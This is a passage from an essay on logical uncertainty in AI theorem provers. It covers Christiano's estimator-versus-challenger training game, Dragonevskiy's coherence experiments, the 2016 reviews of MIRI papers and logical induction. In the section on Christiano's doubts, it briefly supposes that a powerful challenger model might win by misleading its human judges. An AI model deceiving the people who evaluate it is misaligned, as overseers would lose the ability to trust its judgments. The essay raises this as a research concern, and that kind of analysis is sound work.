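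A list of successes also leaves out the failures. Suppose two models each attempt the same 1,000 conjectures and publish proofs of the same 700. The first gave 0.9 to 750 of the conjectures, of which it proved 675, and 0.1 to the other 250, of which it proved 25. The second gave 0.5 to all of them. If a share in a conjecture pays a dollar when the conjecture is proved, a bettor who bought a share in every conjecture at the second model's prices would make an average of 20 cents a share. A bettor who traded at the first model's prices, knowing only its estimates, would make nothing on average. To tell the models apart, we need their estimates from before the search and the conjectures they failed to prove. The VERITAS logs are a small record of this kind, and they show that the critic underrated many theorems that the same model went on to prove.

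The evidence that probabilities improve with scale is also weaker than the evidence that proving does. In Dragonevskiy's comparison of question formats, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was more consistent than the 1.5-billion one, but the 3-billion version was the most consistent of the three, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.021 against 0.064 for the 7-billion version.

The 7-billion model's contradictions were concentrated in particular subjects. It was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities and about who is older than whom. On comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, the typical profit from negations and rephrasings was 0.43 and 0.48, where the maximum for any pair of estimates is 0.5. Dragonevskiy thinks the model contradicts itself on the facts it isn't sure of. If provers behave similarly, the worst contradictions would be about open statements,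 where we most want to use the estimates. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, though, and the trend could easily be different in larger ones.

### Christiano's doubt about transfer

*Learning and logic*, an essay by Paul Christiano on Arbital, begins with tasks where nobody can check whether the learner has succeeded. Most machine learning maximises something measurable, such as accuracy or reward, but if we want a learner to find the mass of a newly discovered particle, we may have no known answer to check its answer against. Christiano thinks mathematical logic is one of the simplest places to study this problem, because a logical sentence has an exact meaning even when nobody can find out whether it is true.

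His toy example is a program f that is short to write but far too slow to run. It takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs 0 or 1. Given x, the task is to find a y for which f(x, y) = 1. If f were fast, a learner could try values of y and collect a reward for each success. Since f is slow, the learner has to estimate the probability that f(x, y) = 1 for values it will never test.

One response is to write the rules of logic into the system by hand. Christiano objects that logic is often a bad internal representation. For example, someone who hears several facts about the order of X, Y and Z should probably picture three points on a line rather than a list of inequalities. Christiano would prefer a system that learns its own representation, because such a system would benefit as learning methods improve.

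The other response is supervised learning, in which a developer samples sentences, asks the model whether they are true, and adjusts it towards the right answers. This works only for sentences simple enough to check. To use the model on harder ones, we have to trust that what it learned carries over to sentences it wasn't trained on, without being able to check whether it does. Christiano finds this plausible for simple functions like multiplication. But judging mathematical sentences draws on many abilities at once, and he would not be surprised if models that did well on easy sentences behaved very strangely on hard ones.

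Developers could also train the model on their own best guesses about hard sentences. The model would then predict human guesses, which, as he says, helps little if the goal is to get past the limits of those guesses.

### A game between an estimator and a challenger

Christiano's tentative solution trains two systems against each other. The estimator, P, assigns probabilities to sentences. The challenger, A, looks for inconsistencies in them. The sentences may contain variables, which count as "for every value", and there is a growing list of observations, meaning sentences known to be true. The challenger may use four checks:

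- **Splitting.** For any sentences φ and ψ, P(φ) must equal P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). If the three numbers are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, the estimator fails.
- **Special cases.** If φ is a claim about every x, adding one of its instances must not change its probability. "x + 0 = x, and 7 + 0 = 7" should get the same probability as "x + 0 = x".
- **Obvious equivalence.** Sentences that are trivially equivalent must get the same probability.
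- **Observations.** A sentence on the list of observations must get probability 1.

In each round, the challenger picks a check, and separate copies of the estimator each assign a probability to one sentence in it without seeing the others. If the probabilities are inconsistent, the estimator receives a penalty and the challenger earns a reward. Christiano suggests a penalty equal to the distance to the nearest consistent set of probabilities, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The challenger maximizes only its reward for the current round. A developer might restrict it to short sentences at first and allow longer ones later.

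These checks are complete in the sense that an estimator that never failed any of them would have probabilities that come from a probability distribution over the possible worlds that fit the observations. If the challenger uses only the observation check, the game is ordinary supervised learning. The other checks also constrain the estimator's probabilities for sentences that nobody has settled. For example, the challenger can force the estimator to be right about the result of a slow computation by going through it one step at a time.

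Christiano worries most that the challenger's questions won't be relevant to the ones we care about. An estimator will always have some inconsistencies, so the challenger will always win some rounds, and training will keep fixing whichever inconsistencies the challenger finds. This only assures us that the estimator is consistent on the kinds of questions the challenger tends to use. If we care about Goldbach's conjecture but the challenger has learned to find contradictions about long sums, the game doesn't help.

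He considers a few repairs. The challenger could get a larger reward for errors on sentences the estimator treats as correlated with the target. A third system could learn a relevance score, which starts at 1 for the target and spreads to connected sentences. Or the challenger could concentrate on short sentences, so that the estimator would at least account for every argument made of short steps. He finds no principled reason to expect any of these to work, and he says the scheme is useless without a solution.

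The other difficulty is that the checks cover only some kinds of argument, and mathematical induction isn't one of them. Suppose the estimator is confident of φ(0), and confident that φ(n) always implies φ(n + 1), but gives φ(1,000,000) a probability of 0.05. The challenger can ask about φ(500,000), then about the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and after about 20 questions it has two neighbouring numbers between which the probability falls. That conflicts with the estimator's confidence in the implication. If the probability falls evenly from 0.95, neighbours differ by less than a millionth, so the penalty is very small, though Christiano thinks a cleverer challenger can limit how much the contradiction shrinks.

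He suspects that this works only because of something special about induction. The estimator might be able to tell that another axiom is true but have no incentive to give it a high probability, because no check penalises ignoring it. Human judges could assess a wider range of arguments, but a powerful challenger might win by misleading them. Someone would also have to decide how much each partial inconsistency should count.

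Christiano worked on the theory of logical uncertainty before turning to effectiveness, and he gives several reasons for the change. He isn't sure that a clean theory exists, and since there is already a "mediocre" one, he thinks it is no longer obvious which further theorems anyone should want. But an effective method is clearly missing, so that problem is well defined. He thinks the practical question matters more if controlling AI soon becomes a serious concern. He also expects work on effectiveness to improve the theory more than theory would improve effectiveness.

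### How recent systems bear on his doubts

When Christiano wrote, few people had applied machine learning to logic, and he thought existing techniques were too weak for it to seem worthwhile. That part of the essay is out of date. Provers now settle statements that no system could have checked then, so developers can train on much harder sentences. But there are still many sentences that provers can't check, and his doubt applies to those as much as before.

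AlphaProof's gains from practising on variants can't remove that doubt, because they cover only problems whose proofs Lean eventually accepted. But they do make it harder to believe that learning fails just past the training data, since provers then shouldn't be able to keep extending the range of problems they can solve.

The variants also suggest a practical approach to relevance. If a challenger could ask only about variants of the target and the relations between them, its questions would at least stay close to the subject. This assumes that statements worded like the target are also close to it in content, but the decisive lemma for a hard theorem often looks nothing like the theorem.

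The bettor in Dragonevskiy's experiments is similar to the challenger, and the results bear on whether consistency spreads beyond the questions asked in training. The bettor could trade only pairs of estimates, yet the model also became more consistent on "taller than" chains and other transitive relations, which involve three sentences. The average guaranteed profit on those relations was 0.0036 for the untrained model, 0.020 after ordinary training on answers, and 0.0015 after training against the bettor and on known facts. In an earlier run without the known facts, the profit on conjunctions was 0.069, about the same as the untrained model's 0.070.

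So consistency carried over to one untrained relation but not clearly to another. Dragonevskiy attributes this to the improved relation sharing its vocabulary with the trained pairs. All the sentences came from templates that he wrote, so nobody had to work out which questions were relevant, which is the problem Christiano regarded as fatal.

### Why the best text predictor can contradict itself

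Most learned provers start as language models, which train by predicting the next word. Dragonevskiy uses an example with two authors to prove that making such a model larger and better at prediction doesn't always make its probabilities coherent.

Suppose two authors write equal amounts, and one always asserts a claim φ while the other always denies it. The first writes in a formal style 80 per cent of the time and the second only 20 per cent of the time, so a formal document has an 80 per cent chance of being by the first author. A perfect predictor will therefore give φ a probability of 0.8 after a formal opening and 0.2 after an informal one.

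A bettor buys half a share of φ in the informal setting for 10 cents and sells half a share in the formal one for 40 cents. The two holdings cancel whether or not φ is true, so the bettor keeps 30 cents. In general, if the probabilities of the two styles are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the prices differ by ρ. Dragonevskiy gives the profit as ρ, which is the profit from trading a whole share on each side. With a limit of one share in total, the profit is ρ/2.

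More data or a bigger model won't remove the contradiction, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the correct predictions under the training objective. The model is also coherent within each style, since it gives φ and not-φ probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the formal setting, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the informal one. The contradiction is between the two styles, which the training objective never compares.

One objection is that conditioning on context is rational, because style is evidence about who is writing and a reasoner who ignored it would predict worse. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that a user who asks a question formally is not a random draw from the two authors. The user picks the wording freely, so it carries no evidence about φ, and the model cannot learn that from the text. He interprets the result as a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need, rather than as faulty reasoning.

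As with critics that forecast a prover's success, the right price for a share depends on what it pays out on. The predictor's 0.8 is the right price for a share that pays if the author of this document asserts φ. Shares on a formal document and an informal one are different bets, so their prices can differ without contradiction. A bettor can profit only if we read both prices as the probability that φ is true. The theorem therefore counts against expecting beliefs about truth to emerge from text prediction alone, but it doesn't show that a predictor is irrational.

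The mathematics is one application of Bayes' rule, and it covers only the first stage of a prover's training. Lean's verdict on a statement doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded, so further training on those verdicts pushes the estimates for different wordings together whenever Lean can settle the statement. This doesn't happen for statements that Lean never settles, so the model may keep any dependence on wording that it learned from its training text.

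### What sceptical reviewers said in 2016

Objections to the theory predate the provers. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, had eight outside experts and four of its own technical advisers anonymously review three MIRI papers. These were the papers on uniform coherence and on learning from delayed answers, and a third about theorem provers that reason about their own reliability. Soares (2016) replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. The paper on logical induction was about to appear and was not among those reviewed, but several of the objections apply to it as well.

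One adviser thought that results about the limit were the wrong thing to study, and wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably. The adviser gave the example of Q-learning, a common way of training agents, which systematically overrates the options it considers. Researchers had shown that a fix called double Q-learning improved real systems. The search described above, which took the best of four noisy scores, had the same problem. Double Q-learning picks the best option with one set of scores and estimates its value with another, independent set. Doing the same in that search would make the average estimate correct. Finding and correcting this error does not require a theory of logical uncertainty.

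Soares agreed that such research is worth doing but thought that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it. He thought MIRI would add more by working on questions they were likely to neglect.

The same adviser argued that a system could miss some pattern and still be quite safe if it is well calibrated about what it doesn't know. But a system with uniform coherence may assign certainty to a statement it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation. Logical inductors have this defect too. Soares answered that he was using simple models to fill basic gaps in understanding, which doesn't really address the objection.

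Others complained about running time and about the lack of natural examples where the new algorithms did better than older ones. Soares granted the second complaint and offered one example. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these as independent, so if each has a probability of 0.9, the first hundred together have a probability of about 0.00003 and all of them together have probability 0. Such a method can't assume the axioms of arithmetic. GPT-f makes a finite version of this mistake when it multiplies the scores of goals that all depend on the same lemma.

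On running time, he said that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. He considered even a doubly exponential algorithm progress, because the existing ideals of inductive reasoning could not be computed at all.

The reviewers were right about the direction of the field. One predicted, based on recent history, that people were unlikely to gain a strongly principled understanding of how practical AI systems reason. Soares largely agreed that this was the default. He thought they disagreed about how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human systems safe without that understanding, and better provers don't settle that question.

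### Whether practical systems come close enough

A similar exchange took place on the forum LessWrong in *We are the Athenians not the Spartans*. One commenter compared decision theories that ignore the cost of computation to designing a vehicle while ignoring drag. A user called endoself replied that the theory is meant to clarify conceptual questions that come up in both abstract and practical settings, and that practical systems will probably be "close enough" to meeting the criterion for many of its lessons to carry over. The commenter answered that nobody needed Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction, to build neural networks.

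endoself is almost certainly the researcher Sam Eisenstat. The user mentions having answered a comment on a post by Scott Garrabrant, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), and the answer there is Eisenstat's.

That post is a good test of the first reply. One of its two obstacles is the problem described above, that a logical inductor can keep wrong beliefs about actions the agent never takes. Garrabrant thinks this problem isn't limited to logical inductors, and provers support his view, since their critics can stay wrong about goals they rate too low to attempt. Logical induction made the problem easy to state. But reinforcement learning researchers have long known that agents need to explore, so it isn't clear how much credit the theory deserves. Eisenstat himself says that online learning theory would give much of the same intuition.

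The claim that practical systems are close enough is an intuition, as he says, and the measurements so far don't support it very well. A prover can fail every attempt at one statement and succeed on every attempt at an equivalent one. The claim might still hold for estimates of whether a statement is true, which hardly anyone has measured.

The complaint about drag also has some merit, since logical induction gives a prover no guidance on what to compute next or when to give up.

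### Whether advanced systems will reason in logic

Another objection in the 2016 reviews was that advanced agents will be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it helps, so problems about systems that reason by proving theorems may never affect them. The reviewers were mainly concerned with self-reference, where a system can't prove that its own proofs are reliable. One of them thought that a reasoner who judged its own reliability from experience, as people do, wouldn't have this problem.

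Soares agreed that practical advanced systems will almost certainly not be based on logic. He used logic because it is the best available language for exact claims about what programs do. He also expected any general intelligence to face questions it lacks time to work out. He added that a heuristic that approximates a method that doesn't work probably won't work well either.

Logical induction supports his first answer. A logical inductor's beliefs come from traders that can use any pattern, and logic only settles their bets, much as Lean only checks what a prover's network guesses. So whether a system reasons in logic has little bearing on how good its guesses about mathematics are.

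We could also leave out formal logic. An agent with access to a computer could run programs, notice which ones give the same outputs, and use a fast one to predict a slow one. That covers a lot of practical reasoning about computation. If a program is too slow to run and has no fast substitute, the agent would have to extend patterns from shorter runs, which depends on the same kind of transfer that Christiano doubted.

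### A recipe, a yardstick and a guarantee

The argument from trained systems has a different force depending on what someone wants the theory for.

The logical induction algorithm can't compete with even a small trained network as a prover, and neither its inventors nor Soares claimed it could. The most directly borrowed idea is training a model against a bettor, for which Dragonevskiy credits logical induction among other sources. So far, this has worked only on small models and template sentences.

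The argument that trained systems make the theory unnecessary as a yardstick undermines itself, because anyone who claims that these systems guess well needs a definition of guessing well. Coherence has a good claim to be part of that definition, because moving incoherent estimates to the nearest coherent ones always reduces their total squared error. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.6 to not-A. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. If A is true, the error falls from 0.45 to 0.405, and if A is false, it falls from 0.65 to 0.605. Dragonevskiy proves that the improvement holds in every possible world, for any incoherent set of estimates, even when the repair enforces only some of the logical relations.

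The reduction in squared error doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. When he repaired the raw estimates of a small untrained model in this way, its yes-or-no accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on pairs of a statement and its negation but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent on pairs of rephrasings. Making two estimates agree helps little if both are near chance.

These measurements draw more on de Finetti's work than on logical induction, and a tester could run most of them without knowing the latter theory. Logical induction adds something narrower to the evaluation. It separates confidence in a statement from the ability to prove it, explains why a failed search shouldn't count as a refutation, and requires estimates to reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. Ordinary benchmarks test none of these. The logical induction criterion can't itself be the test, because no finite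 record can violate it.

The remaining use for a theory is to give some assurance about estimates for statements that nobody can check. The success of trained systems doesn't do much to show that such a theory is unnecessary, since all the evidence for that success comes from statements that somebody did check. The theorem that simple bettors can't profit against a system with low training error also assumes that new statements resemble the training data, and open problems may not.

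Logical induction doesn't supply the assurance either, since it gives no time by which its prices must be good, but there are weaker guarantees for finite cases. Dragonevskiy adapts an old result in probability logic to chains of reasoning with uncertain premises. Suppose a model starts from a claim at 0.99 and takes ten steps, each relying on one unproved lemma that it also rates at 0.99, and its estimates violate each rule of inference by at most 0.005. Doubt then grows by at most 0.015 a step, so the model must give the conclusion at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.15 = 0.84. If it gives less, a bettor can profit. Provers that break a theorem into lemmas could use this bound before proving any of them. The bound limits how far the estimate for the conclusion can fall below the estimates for the lemmas, but it can't show that the lemmas are true.

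A theory with deadlines for accuracy might also be possible if it covered fewer sentences. The proof that no computable rule can determine when a logical inductor's prices become accurate depends on covering every sentence, including those that the axioms never settle. But a reasoner can meet a deadline for a claim such as "this program prints 7 within a trillion steps" by running the program and setting the price to 0 or 1. A useful theorem would have to guarantee a good estimate sooner than that.
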